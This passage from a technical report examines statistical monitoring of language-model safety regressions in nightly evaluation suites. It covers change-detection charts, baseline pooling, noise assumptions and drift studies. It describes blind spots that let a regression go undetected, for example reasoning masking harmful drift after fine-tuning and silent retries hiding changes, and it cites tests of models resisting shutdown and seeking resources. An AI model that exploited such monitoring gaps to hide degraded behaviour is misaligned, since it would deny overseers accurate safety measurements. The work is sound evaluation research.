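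But this product is a poor monitor for a change that comes late. On an unchanged model it typically shrinks by about a third every night. After 100 good nights it would be vanishingly small, and a regression would need about 95 nights just to bring it back to 1. As with Page's score, the remedy is to prevent good results from counting against later evidence. An e-detector, a construction by Shin and colleagues from 2022, does this by starting a new product every night and combining them all. In its additive form, the update is

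$$M_t = (M_{t-1} + 1) \times e_t$$

where $e_t$ is the combined factor for night *t*. On an unchanged model, $M_t$ averages at most *t*. If the evaluator raises an alarm when it reaches γ, the average run length therefore has to be at least γ. Replacing $M_{t-1} + 1$ with the larger of $M_{t-1}$ and 1 gives Page's chart on a multiplicative scale.

With γ = 338, the e-detector takes about 12 nights to find the regression, compared with 8.3 for Page's chart with its threshold set by Siegmund's formula. In return, the evaluator doesn't have to know the exact baseline or the distribution of the noise. They only have to assume that on an unchanged model each prompt has at most a 5% chance of an unsafe response, whatever happened earlier. They do need to set a limit that separates acceptable from unacceptable rates, so if the true baseline is 3%, the e-detector will not treat a rise to 5% as a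 regression.

*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) removes this requirement. The method uses confidence sequences, which are series of intervals, one for each sample size, that all contain the true value with a chosen probability, such as 95%. DISCERN's confidence limits work the same way. The evaluator builds one sequence forwards from the oldest run and, every night, builds a second one backwards from the newest run. If no change has occurred, all the intervals in both sequences should contain the true rate, so the method raises an alarm when an interval from one sequence doesn't overlap with an interval from the other. When each sequence has an error probability of α, the average run length is at least 1/(2α) − 3/2. For safety regressions, a one-sided version reacts only to rises in the rate.

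A simpler version uses only the forward sequence and stops when two of its intervals no longer overlap. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to α, but it still computes the newer intervals from all the old runs, so when a change comes late, the detection delay grows roughly with the square root of the number of good runs before it. The backward sequence removes this dependence because it can use the new runs alone.

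E-values can also help when reliable labels are expensive. Suppose a judge model scores every response, but only human labels count as correct. Csillag and colleagues compute the factor from the judge's verdict and have people label a random sample of responses. For each labelled response, they subtract the factor for the judge's verdict from the factor for the human label, divide the difference by the probability of sampling that response, and add the result to the original factor. On average, this correction exactly cancels the judge's errors, so the false-alarm guarantee still holds if the judge is biased, although detection may be slower. They show that the corrected values can replace ordinary e-values in any procedure built on them, including change-point detectors.

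They report that their method often reduced labelling costs by a factor of 100 to 1,000 in their case studies. The savings are smaller when the regression is small. To keep the product from becoming negative, people must label a share of responses at least equal to one minus the ratio of the smallest factor to the largest. With factors of 0.9895 and 1.2, that is 17.5%, or 83 of the 475 responses every night. With factors closer to one, the evaluator could have people label only 1%, but the product would then need about 125 nights to grow from 1 to 338, even with a perfect judge.

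Researchers have used sequential tests to detect shifts in language-model behavior. At ICLR 2025, Richter and colleagues presented an audit test that compares a model's scored outputs with those of a reference version and stops once it has enough evidence of a difference. The evaluator can set a tolerance so that trivial differences don't cause an alarm. This test and DISCERN, which followed in 2026, both check whether two given versions differ. If the model behind an interface changes halfway through such a test, earlier outputs that matched the reference dilute the evidence. An evaluator who expects changes at unknown dates therefore needs an e-detector or another method that can start again.

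### What the methods require and what they guarantee

| Method | What the evaluator supplies | What it does with history | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page's chart | Baseline, σ, shift to detect | Keeps one running score | Average run length, with the shortest worst-case delay |
| Window-limited CUSUM | Baseline, σ, smallest relevant shift, window | Keeps a score and the last *w* runs | Average run length |
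| FOCuS | σ, and a baseline or earlier runs | Searches every starting date | Average run length, after calibrating the threshold |
| Simple training-sample monitor | Stable training runs | Adds up all runs since training | Chance of ever raising a false alarm, for long training samples |
| TWIN | Stable training runs | Compares the newest runs with the oldest, at many lengths | Same as above, with short delays for late changes |
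| ADWIN | Permitted error probability | Drops the older part when two parts differ | Chance of a false cut at each step |
| E-detector | Highest acceptable violation rate | Starts a new product every night | Average run length, without assuming normality |
| Backward confidence sequences | A bound on the noise or the range of results | Compares intervals from both ends | Average run length, with an unknown baseline |
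| Prediction-powered e-values | A judge and some random human labels | Depends on the detector that uses them | That detector's guarantee |

The guarantees in the last column are not interchangeable. A 5% chance of any false alarm over 2,000 nights corresponds to an average run length of about 39,000. Comparing a TWIN monitor at that level with a Page's chart set for an average run length of 338 would therefore make TWIN look slower than it is.

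### How much delay generality adds

A method that assumes less takes longer to detect a shift, as TWIN's results show. Bastian and Kutta calibrated TWIN by simulation to a 5% chance of a false alarm over 2,000 monitored runs, with 100 training runs. For a shift of half a standard deviation, its median delay was 96 runs if the change came after 400 monitored runs and 98 if it came after 1,000. An ideal Page's chart, with the same false-alarm probability, the exact baseline and the right allowance, would take about 60 by Siegmund's formula. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, TWIN's median delays were 314.5 and 332, compared with about 196 for the ideal chart. TWIN takes about 60% to 70% longer, but no evaluator with 100 old runs has the exact baseline that the ideal chart requires.

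The paper also compared TWIN with a method by Yi Yu and colleagues that repeats a retrospective CUSUM test after every run. Their method was faster for the larger shift, with median delays of 78 and 81. For the smaller shift, it was slower and missed more changes. When the change came after 400 runs, their method raised an alarm in 72% of series, compared with 96% for TWIN. So neither method is best for all shifts, even when both have the same false-alarm rate.

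Calibration by simulation matters a lot in that comparison. Yu and colleagues' theory also provides thresholds that are valid for any sample size. When Bastian and Kutta applied them with a noise bound estimated from the training runs, the method never raised a false alarm but had almost no power to detect the changes they tried. Thresholds from resampling the training data were too lenient, producing false alarms in 15.9% of series instead of 5% with 50 training runs and independent normal noise.

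Backward confidence sequences are slower still. In one of Shekhar and Ramdas's simulations, the mean rose by 0.4 standard deviations after run 800, and in the trial they illustrate, the alarm came at run 1,264, a delay of 464 runs. They suggest α = 0.001 as a rough guide, which guarantees an average run length of about 500. Page's chart with that average run length, the exact baseline and the right allowance would need about 35 runs. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the backward method's true average run length is probably much longer than the guaranteed one.

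The same calculation for the running example shows that a monitor without a fixed window can still need a long history. Suppose the evaluator requires an average run length of at least 338 and every run measures exactly the true rate. With an exact baseline, the two sequences would stop overlapping 23 nights after the update. With 1,000 old runs it takes 32 nights, and with 100 it takes 87. With 40 it takes 394, because the forward interval is so wide that the backward one has to be very narrow to avoid overlapping it.

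When an update's date is in the log, the fixed comparison works better than any of these monitors. Monitoring is useful for changes whose dates are not recorded. If a provider alters the model on an unrecorded date 1,000 nights into monitoring, a sum counted from the start of monitoring would take most of a year to detect the regression. The extra weeks that a general method needs are a short delay by comparison.

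## Whether older results are comparable with current ones

All the calculations so far have assumed that every run before the update had the same true violation rate. A history of several hundred runs will rarely meet that condition, because it usually spans more than one version of the model. (The figures for the running example are again worked arithmetic.)

### How an older version can hide a regression

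Suppose the evaluator has 100 old runs. The first 80 come from a version of the model with a violation rate of 7%, and the last 20 come from an improved version with a rate of 5%. An update then raises the rate to 6%. The mean of the old runs is (80 × 7 + 20 × 5) / 100, or 6.6%. Compared with that baseline, the 1-point regression looks like a 0.6-point improvement.

The fixed comparison at the update date detects this regression 73% of the time when it uses ten post-update runs and only the 20 comparable old ones. When it uses all 100 old runs, it almost never detects a rise, and 44% of the time it shows a statistically significant improvement. Page's chart does no better, because its score tends to fall by 1.1 a night after the update. With a threshold of 4, the average wait for an alarm is about 35,600 nights by Siegmund's formula, or almost a century.

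The retrospective CUSUM test raises an alarm for the wrong event. If every run measures exactly the true rate, the statistic reaches 3.47 at the split after run 80, where the model improved, but only 0.52 at the latest update. Mixing runs from before and after that improvement also inflates the noise estimate, because the standard deviation of the 100 old runs is about 1.28 points instead of 1.

If the older version was safer than the current one, combining their results makes the baseline too low. With 80 older runs at 4% and 20 current runs at 5%, the baseline is 4.2%. The fixed comparison would then flag a harmless update 67% of the time, and Page's chart would raise a false alarm about every 12 nights. An evaluator would soon notice that something was wrong with the chart. A baseline that is too high is harder to notice because it leads to fewer alarms, which is what evaluators hope to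 see.

### How similar the older version has to be

Old runs with a slightly different rate can still be worth including, because they reduce the random error in the baseline. Suppose there are *j* runs of the current version and *q* runs of an older one. Write *g* for the gap between the two versions' true rates, divided by the standard deviation of a single run. The mean of the current runs alone has a squared error of 1/*j* on average, in units of σ². Pooling all the runs lowers the variance to 1/(*q* + *j*) but adds a bias of *qg*/(*q* + *j*). Pooling therefore lowers the mean squared error only if

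$$\frac{1}{q+j} + \left(\frac{q\,g}{q+j}\right)^2 < \frac{1}{j}$$

which simplifies to

$$g < \sqrt{\frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{j}}$$

With 80 old runs and 20 current ones, the limit is 0.25, or a quarter of a percentage point in the running example, where the actual gap was two points. Even one old run would have made that baseline worse, because the limit for *q* = 1 is 1.02 points.

The right-hand side of the rule is also the standard error of the measured difference between the two versions. So pooling helps only when the true gap is smaller than the typical error in measuring it, which makes the condition very hard to check. A two-sided 5% test would detect a gap at the limit only 17% of the time. The gap would have to be about 0.7 points, nearly three times the limit, for the test to detect it 80% of the time. An evaluator who pools two versions because a test found no significant difference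 between them could easily make the baseline less accurate.

Economists have studied the same choice in forecasting. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that when a series has shifted, including some data from before the shift can lower a forecast's variance by more than it adds in bias. Using only data from after the shift, which is the standard advice, is therefore not always best. Pesaran and Timmermann proved that the best share of older data is larger when the shift is small and when few observations follow it. The rule above has both properties, since a small *j* raises the limit.

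Their third condition concerns noise. The noisier the older data are relative to the new data, the less useful they are. For example, if the older version's runs used half as many prompts, their variance would be about twice as large, and the limit would fall from 0.25 to 0.22.

A forecaster can tolerate a larger gap between versions than an evaluator can, though. Squared error counts bias and random error equally, but the fixed comparison accounts only for random error. At a gap of 0.25, where pooling leaves the squared error unchanged, the pooled baseline is off by 0.2 points and the chance of flagging a harmless update rises from 5% to about 9%. To keep the false-alarm rate near 5%, an evaluator therefore needs versions that are closer than the rule requires.

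Runs from an older version are more useful for estimating σ, because the gap between versions doesn't affect the spread within each one. In the example, measuring all 100 runs against their own version's mean cuts the typical error in σ by more than half, compared with using only the 20 current runs. The evaluator would have to adjust for the difference in rates, because a rate of 7% naturally varies more between runs than a rate of 5% (1.17 points against 1).

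### Giving old runs less weight

An evaluator doesn't have to choose between using old runs fully and dropping them. If the gap is known, the weights that minimise the baseline's squared error count each old run as

$$\frac{1}{1 + q\,g^2}$$

of a current run. However many old runs there are, together they can never count for more than 1/*g*² current ones. The next table applies this to 80 old runs and 20 current ones. The three middle columns give the typical error of the baseline (the root of its mean squared error) in percentage points.

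| Gap (points) | Current runs only | All runs, equal weight | Best weights | What the 80 old runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 80 runs |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 44 runs |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 13 runs |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 4 runs |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 1 run |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.60 | 0.22 | a quarter of a run |

Old runs can do harm if they are weighted equally with new ones. With the right weights they never do harm, but they contribute almost nothing when the gap is one point or more.

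Anatolyev and Kitov (2007), in *Using all observations when forecasting under structural breaks*, kept every observation but gave each interval between breaks its own weight, which lowered the prediction error in their simulations. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal forecasts in the presence of structural breaks*, showed that when breaks are sudden, the best weight varies between regimes but not within them. For a safety suite, this means that all runs of the same model version should get equal weight. When the level changes continuously, the best weights largely match those of exponential smoothing, which the EWMA chart also uses. An exponentially weighted baseline therefore suits a model that drifts, while a model that changes in steps on known dates needs one weight per version.

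The difficulty is that *g* is unknown, and the evaluator has to estimate it from the same noisy runs. Pesaran and Timmermann warn that analysts often estimate both the timing and the size of a break poorly, and they find that knowing the date helps even when the size is unknown. A developer with an update log has the date. For the size, they propose two ways around the problem:

- Cross-validation tries several windows, checks how well each would have predicted the most recent results, and keeps the best.
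- Forecast combination averages the predictions from several windows, either equally or with more weight on those that predicted well.

They expect a single window to work well when the break is large and clear, and averaging to work better when it is small. The size matters in the running example, where the mean before the update is 5% over the last 10 or 20 runs, 6% over the last 40 and 6.5% over the last 80. Cross-validation over the latest nights would quickly reject the two longer windows, whereas a plain average of the four means gives a baseline of 5.6%, which hides more than half of the regression.

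An evaluator with results from several past versions could also use the typical gap between them in the formula above. If successive versions have usually differed by half a point, 80 runs of the previous version are about as informative as four of the current one. Whether old versions are worth keeping in the baseline then depends on how much safety behavior usually changes from one version to the next.

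### How much changes between generations

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared older and newer models from four commercial families. Twenty-six professional red teamers wrote 726 prompts, half text only and half with an image, meant to draw out harmful responses. The researchers gave the same prompts to one model from each family and later to its successor. People who didn't know which model had produced a response rated its harmfulness, giving 82,256 ratings across the two phases. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. Its last column is a calculation of the overall change in run standard deviations, assuming a suite of 475 prompts had measured the newer rate.

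| Older and newer model | All prompts | Text only | With images | Gap (*g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% | 5.6 |
| Pixtral 12B, Large | 62% → 55% | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% | 3.1 |
| Qwen VL Plus, Omni | 39% → 34% | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% | 2.3 |

Every gap is far above the pooling limit. Even with the smallest gap, 2.3, any number of runs of the old model would be worth less than a fifth of one current run. In the GPT and Qwen families, the rates for the two kinds of prompt also moved in opposite directions, so the overall rate understates how much changed.

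The exact figures are uncertain for two reasons. First, 17 people rated the first phase and 12 rated the second, so part of the change may come from the raters. Standard errors are about four times as large for comparisons across the phases as for comparisons within the first. Second, the paper's main text gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5 than its appendix. The table uses the appendix rates, which agree with the overall changes Ford and colleagues report. Using the main-text rates would make the rise in these two families even larger.

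An audit of smaller open models, *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers more versions. It tests three successive generations from each of four release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with three prompt wordings. Testing the 12 models took 180 evaluations of 200 questions each, or about 36,000 answers.

From one generation to the next, benchmark scores moved up or down by an average of 8.00 points. To see how much of this could be noise, Fan and colleagues simulated models whose true scores never changed, and the average movement was 2.22 points. The simulation treats all the results as independent, which they aren't, so the authors offer it as a reference point and not as a significance test. The result doesn't depend on models getting bigger, since scores still moved by an average of 7.68 points in the five transitions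 where model size stayed the same.

The average change on the two safety benchmarks, calculated from the scores in the paper, was 6.4 points. Scores got worse in seven of the 16 transitions between versions (44%), close to the 47.5% for all five benchmarks. So an evaluator can't assume that older versions were less safe and that a pooled baseline will always be too high.

This audit is weaker evidence about refusals than about change in general. Its safety benchmarks scored short answers against labels that a rule had assigned, and no model had more than 12 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues recommend measuring again after any change to the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into units for the model), the chat template, the model's size or the training recipe, rather than reusing an old score. That list is too short for a safety suite because it leaves out system prompts and safeguards.

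The reasoning setting also belongs on the list. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its answers showed no shift until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. If a developer shortens the reasoning halfway through a series, the runs before and after the change aren't comparable, even though nobody has retrained the model.

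### Changes under an unchanged name

A history can also mix different versions of a model when the name stays the same. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025), which tests whether models try to persuade people of harmful things, evaluated snapshots of Gemini 2.5 Pro from March, May and June 2025. Google changed the version it served twice while the test was being developed. For topics such as committing physical violence, the latest snapshot attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. If an evaluator had pooled the three, the baseline would have been so high that a later regression of 10 or 20 points from the June level could have looked like an improvement.

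Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that the balance between harmful and helpful behavior in ChatGPT-5 reversed within about two months. They tested the model through gpt-5-chat-latest, a fixed name in OpenAI's programming interface that OpenAI can point at a newer version at any time. A second model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas for 20 turns, and a judge model scored each reply for harmful behavior, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behavior, such as suggesting outside help. Harmful behavior was roughly ten times as common as helpful behavior in mid-August 2025, but in early October helpful behavior was more common, by a similar factor.

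The comparison uses only 14 opening prompts, and the August results come from an earlier project, SpiralBench, so differences in set-up could have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both projects, so a change in the other model is the likelier explanation. Kirgis and colleagues also found that ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behavior through the programming interface as on the ChatGPT website, so an evaluator who switches from one to the other can't treat the new results as a continuation of the old ones.

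*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) is a well-known precedent for this finding. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of two OpenAI models on 100 sensitive questions that the models should not answer directly. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2% to 8%. With the questions wrapped in a popular jailbreak, GPT-4's rate fell from 78% to 31% and GPT-3.5's stayed near 100%. GPT-4's fall is far too large to be chance. GPT-3.5's rise from 2% to 8% is less certain, since an unpaired exact test on those totals gives a p-value of about 0.10.

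These cases probably exaggerate the typical change. Chen and colleagues say they wanted to show that substantial drift exists, and a reversal is more likely to be published than two months of stability. Kaplan adds that neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues state the smallest change their measurements could detect. Neither group establishes how often such changes happen, although *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) reports detecting policy changes that companies had not announced.

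Some updates barely change average performance. When Kübler and colleagues stored a model's weights with fewer bits, its accuracy changed by about 0.1 points. If a change in serving affected the violation rate by as little, pooling would be worthwhile, because 80 earlier runs would be worth 44 current ones. But accuracy fell by 0.8 points in another of their variants, and with a change that large, the 80 earlier runs would be worth fewer than two. The evidence therefore favours starting a new baseline whenever the weights change, and treating smaller changes as harmless only after a paired comparison has put a tight limit on their effect. The case for using a long history still holds, but only within one version.

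### When the decline begins inside the reference period

Even a history from a single version can mislead if the model was already getting worse while the evaluator collected the baseline. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran into this problem with monitors that follow a single conversation. The problem also applies to nightly suites, but the study's detection rates don't, because its "history" consists of earlier turns in the same dialogue rather than results from different model versions.

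Şenol tested three models on 100-turn dialogues. In each dialogue, the model had to keep track of something, such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses, and answer a question with one exact answer at every turn. When the models could see the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even in dialogues whose questions never got harder. Şenol had intended to use those dialogues as the monitor's baseline for setting thresholds with a 5% false-alarm rate. Because accuracy in them declined from the first turn, most configurations had no accuracy threshold that met that target.

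In a second version of the experiment, the model saw a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation. This removed the early collapse and left only the drops in accuracy that Şenol had scheduled by making the questions harder. Within 33 turns, a CUSUM on the average accuracy of the last 20 turns detected 6 of 18 scheduled drifts for one model and 1 of 18 for another. A contaminated reference period can't explain these low detection rates. The monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40, because it needed 20 turns to fill its window and then ignored the next 20 values. In two of the three schedules, the first change came at turn 34.

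Şenol later tried a CUSUM on the unaveraged results, using turns 1 to 30 as a fixed baseline. It found 13 to 15 of the 18 drifts, depending on the model, but for one model it also raised alarms in 3 of the 12 dialogues that had no scheduled change. Since Şenol designed this version after seeing the first results, it is weaker evidence than the original test. It also couldn't have detected the early collapse, which would have fallen inside its baseline.

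The same thing happens in a nightly pipeline if a provider changes the model during the baseline runs. Suppose the baseline is 40 runs and the rate rose from 5% to 6% after the 25th. The baseline rate is then 5.4%, and Page's chart with a threshold of 4 takes about 18 nights to raise an alarm instead of eight. If the rate rose steadily from 5% to 6% over the 40 runs and then stayed there, the baseline rate is 5.5% and the delay is about 27 nights. If the change came before the first of the 40 runs, the baseline rate is already 6% and the chart can't detect the regression.

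An evaluator can test the reference period for a change before relying on it. The unweighted retrospective CUSUM test works best when the change is near the middle of the period. For a sudden rise after 25 of 40 runs, which is close to the middle, the statistic would cross its threshold at the true split about 60% of the time. For the gradual rise, it would cross the threshold at the midpoint only about 13% of the time. Comparing the newest baseline runs with a stored result from the version that evaluators originally approved would be a better check, provided the scorer hasn't changed.

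## Whether the noise is what the test assumes

Almost every threshold, delay and power figure so far has used a standard deviation of one percentage point for a single run. That value treats the 475 responses as independent and each night as a fresh draw. Real suites often break both conditions. If the true σ is larger than the assumed one, there are too many false alarms, and if it is smaller, the evaluator waits longer than necessary to find a regression. (The figures for the running example are worked arithmetic, and those for Page's chart use Siegmund's approximation.)

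### Paraphrases, fixed prompts and replaced prompts

Suppose the 475 prompts are really 95 questions in five wordings each. A model that answers one wording unsafely is more likely to answer the other four unsafely, so the suite contains less information than its size suggests. With *w* wordings per question and a correlation of *c* between two wordings of the same question, the variance of the rate is larger by a factor of

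$$1 + (w-1)\,c$$

Statisticians call this factor the design effect. With *c* = 0.4 it is 2.6, so σ is 1.6 points instead of 1. If the evaluator draws new questions every night but sets up Page's chart with the smaller σ, false alarms occur about every 33 nights instead of every 338. The evaluator can fix this by first averaging the wordings of each question, then treating the 95 averages as the sample.

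Kaplan used six wordings per question and reported design effects of 0.9 to 3.0 across six comparisons. For each model and reasoning setting, the design effect was larger when the model had changed more, presumably because the change affected some questions much more than others.

Using the same prompts every night instead lowers σ. Suppose 19 of the 475 prompts always draw an unsafe response, ten do so half the time, and the rest never do. The average is 24 violations, about 5%, but only the ten uncertain prompts vary between nights, so the standard deviation is 1.6 prompts, or 0.33 points. An evaluator who assumes a standard deviation of one point needs about eight nights to detect a one-point regression, compared with about two using a correctly tuned chart.

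That precision applies only to those 475 prompts. An update can permanently change the outcomes of individual prompts without changing the violation rate over all prompts of that kind. If 18 prompts switch permanently, each equally likely to start or stop producing a violation, the number of violations in the suite typically changes by √18, or about 4, which moves the rate by 0.9 points. That is nearly three times the night-to-night σ, so the chart may well raise an alarm. Only fresh prompts can show whether a rise extends beyond the suite.

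*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the same point about published benchmarks. Several report intervals that count only the variation between reruns of the same tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, such intervals do not overlap for 4 of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. When Messing also allowed for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the models, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

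The worst arrangement for a chart is to keep one set of prompts for a month and then replace it. Within a month σ is 0.33 points, but scores on two random sets typically differ by about 1.3 points, which is more than the regression. The evaluator has to start a new baseline at each replacement, or run both sets for a few nights to measure the difference.

### Nights that resemble each other

Serving conditions can make neighbouring nights similar even when the prompts are fresh. Suppose the correlation between one night and the next is 0.3, between nights two apart 0.3², and so on. The variance of a long average is then larger by a factor of

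$$\frac{1+0.3}{1-0.3} \approx 1.86$$

and its standard deviation by a factor of 1.36. An evaluator who ignores this gets many more false alarms:

| Method | False alarms if nights are independent | With a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed comparison, 40 old runs and 10 new | 5% | about 14% |
| Retrospective CUSUM test, long series | 5% | about 27% |
| Page's chart, threshold of 4 | one in 338 nights | very roughly one in 50 to 100 nights |

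The value of 0.3 is only an illustration. A correlation of that size is hard to confirm from a short history, because an estimate from 40 runs has a standard error of about 0.16.

A lasting difference between servers is harder to remove by averaging. Kaplan found that readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between server instances, although the differences were no longer statistically significant once he excluded replies that took no position. In the running example, a server offset with a standard deviation of only 0.65 points would give any two nights on the same server a correlation of 0.3. Unlike the correlation in the table, this one doesn't fade as the nights get further apart, so more runs on the same server never reduce the error from the offset.

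For open-weight models, which many companies host, the choice of host can matter even more. *You Cannot Pick a Provider from the Price List* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 providers of the same Llama model and measured accuracies from 40% to 75% on maths problems. The samples were small, but a larger test also found one provider far below the others on multi-step reasoning. An evaluator who reaches a model through a service that switches between providers could mistake a switch for a regression. The researchers avoided this by pinning every request to one provider.

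### Comparing a model with itself

A null test checks the assumed noise by comparing a model with itself. The true difference is zero, so about 5% of the 95% confidence intervals should exclude zero. A higher share means the evaluator has underestimated the noise.

Kaplan built a full study around this check. He tested two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, and Llama 3.1 8B, which doesn't. The suite had three parts:

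- 30 questions on whether the model declines resources or powers that its task doesn't require.
- 30 questions on whether it accepts being stopped or modified.
- 35 harmful requests from HarmBench.

Each question in the first two parts had six wordings, and another model classified the replies.

Every version of each model answered every prompt twice. Across 40 versions and settings, the interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in two cases on self-interest, one on oversight and none on harmful requests. That is three out of 120, when six would be expected by chance, so the intervals were not too narrow. On self-interest, the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. Without this null test, a reader could mistake a gap of that size for a change in the model.

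Kaplan also divided the noise in the self-interest comparisons into its sources. The classifier accounted for 2% to 16% of the variance and the models' randomness for 73% to 96%. The remainder came from real differences between versions that varied by question. When the classifier scored 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels stayed the same. Adding questions would therefore improve precision, but a more consistent classifier would barely help.

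A null test can detect only variation from conditions that differ between its two samples. If both samples come from one session on one server, the test can't reveal variation between servers. In the null tests by Kübler and colleagues, moving a model to other hardware changed about twice as many answers as rerunning it on the same hardware. A null test for a nightly suite should therefore compare different nights and, if the pipeline uses several servers, different servers.

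### Known doses and the smallest detectable shift

A suite can pass a null test and still be too insensitive to detect a regression. To test sensitivity, Kaplan fine-tuned the models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, replacing a chosen share of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. He compared each model with one fine-tuned only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful answers from that of fine-tuning itself. The table shows the change in the share of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points.

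| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Llama | not tested | not tested | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |

The smallest shift that a comparison detects 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, this was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, whose answers varied little because nearly all were acceptable. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama. The 4.7-point drop in the table is below that range, and Kaplan treats it as undetected.

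The smallest shift detectable with the 35 harmful requests was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable shift takes four times as many requests, so detecting the one-point regression in the running example would take at least 4,000. An evaluator with a few dozen prompts per topic can detect a collapse in refusals but not a small decline.

The hidden shift mentioned in the previous section is clearest at the 75% dose. With reasoning on, the 90% interval for the change lay within 3 points of zero, although the same weights were 30 points worse with reasoning off. More runs with reasoning on would only have narrowed the interval around a very small change. In a separate experiment, even reasoning capped at 256 tokens (a few sentences) reduced the drop at this dose from 21 points to 5.

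Kaplan suggests several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers without it. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. The study covers two small models that were deliberately fine-tuned, with only one training run for most doses, so it doesn't show how often an ordinary update would hide a regression this way. But it supports running a suite both with and without reasoning if customers can switch reasoning off.

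The way a test handles unfinished replies can also bias a rate. Kaplan discarded replies that hit the token limit and asked again. In an exploratory comparison, more of the drift seemed to come from the longest deliberations, so the retries may have hidden some of it. A pipeline that silently retries timeouts could also hide drift, especially if an update makes the model reason for longer.

### Whether the usual standard errors are half the right size

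Kaplan cites Messing's finding that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small. In the current version of Messing's paper, the range is 53% to 70% for its applications to safety and ideology, so the corrected standard error is 2.1 to 3.3 times the usual one. If the same correction applied to σ in the running example, δ would fall from 1 to between 0.3 and 0.5, and even a well-tuned chart would need 23 to 45 nights.

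Most of the correction doesn't apply to a nightly series, though. Messing's standard error includes the variation that would come from changing the judge model or rewording its instructions. That is the right measure for reporting a violation rate as a fact about the model. But if an evaluator keeps the judge and its instructions fixed, the judge's usual leniency or strictness affects the runs before and after an update equally, so it cancels in the comparison.

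Messing projects that averaging several judges would reduce the variance more than any other single change, while Kaplan finds that the judge contributes little noise. These findings are compatible because they cover different sources of noise. Kaplan rescored replies with the same classifier, which measures how consistent it is with itself. Messing's analysis also includes how much different judges disagree.

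More data from one judge can't remove disagreement between judges. Messing simulated 95% intervals on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, using one judge with one set of instructions, and checked how often they contained the average over three judges and five sets of instructions. With 100 comparisons the intervals had reasonable coverage, but with 2,000 they contained that average only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result from one judge and one set of instructions.

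The cancellation can also fail if a new version writes in a style that the judge scores more leniently, because the judge's bias then changes along with the model. Messing's breakdown doesn't capture such interactions between judge and model. To check for them, an evaluator needs people to label a sample of responses from both versions.

### When violations are rare

The normal distribution also fits poorly when violations are rare. At a true rate of 0.1%, a night of 475 prompts has 0.475 violations on average. Three violations are enough to cross a threshold three standard deviations above the baseline, and an unchanged model produces three or more on about one night in 80. If the counts were normally distributed, that threshold would give a false alarm on only about one night in 740. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) give a similar warning about error bars in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM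 Evals*. They accept the normal approximation for benchmarks with thousands of examples but argue that it fails on small, specialised ones.

In 1999, Reynolds and Stoumbos described a chart for yes-or-no outcomes that avoids the approximation by scoring each response separately. The evaluator chooses an acceptable violation rate $p_0$ and a rate $p_1$ to detect. An unsafe response adds ln($p_1$/$p_0$) to the score, and a safe one adds the negative amount ln((1 − $p_1$)/(1 − $p_0$)). The chart otherwise works like Page's, with an alarm at a threshold *h*. For a rise from 5% to 6%, an unsafe response adds 0.182 and a safe one subtracts 0.0106, so about 17 safe responses offset one unsafe response.

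After the rise, the average gain per prompt is

$$\mathrm{KL} = p_1 \ln\frac{p_1}{p_0} + (1-p_1)\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The detection delay is approximately *h*/KL. With *h* = ln 100, or about 4.6, the delays are as follows.

| Rise in the violation rate | Prompts until the alarm | Nights of 475 prompts |
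|---|---|---|
| 5% to 6% | 4,600 | 10 |
| 5% to 10% | 220 | 0.5 |
| 1% to 2% | 1,200 | 2.5 |
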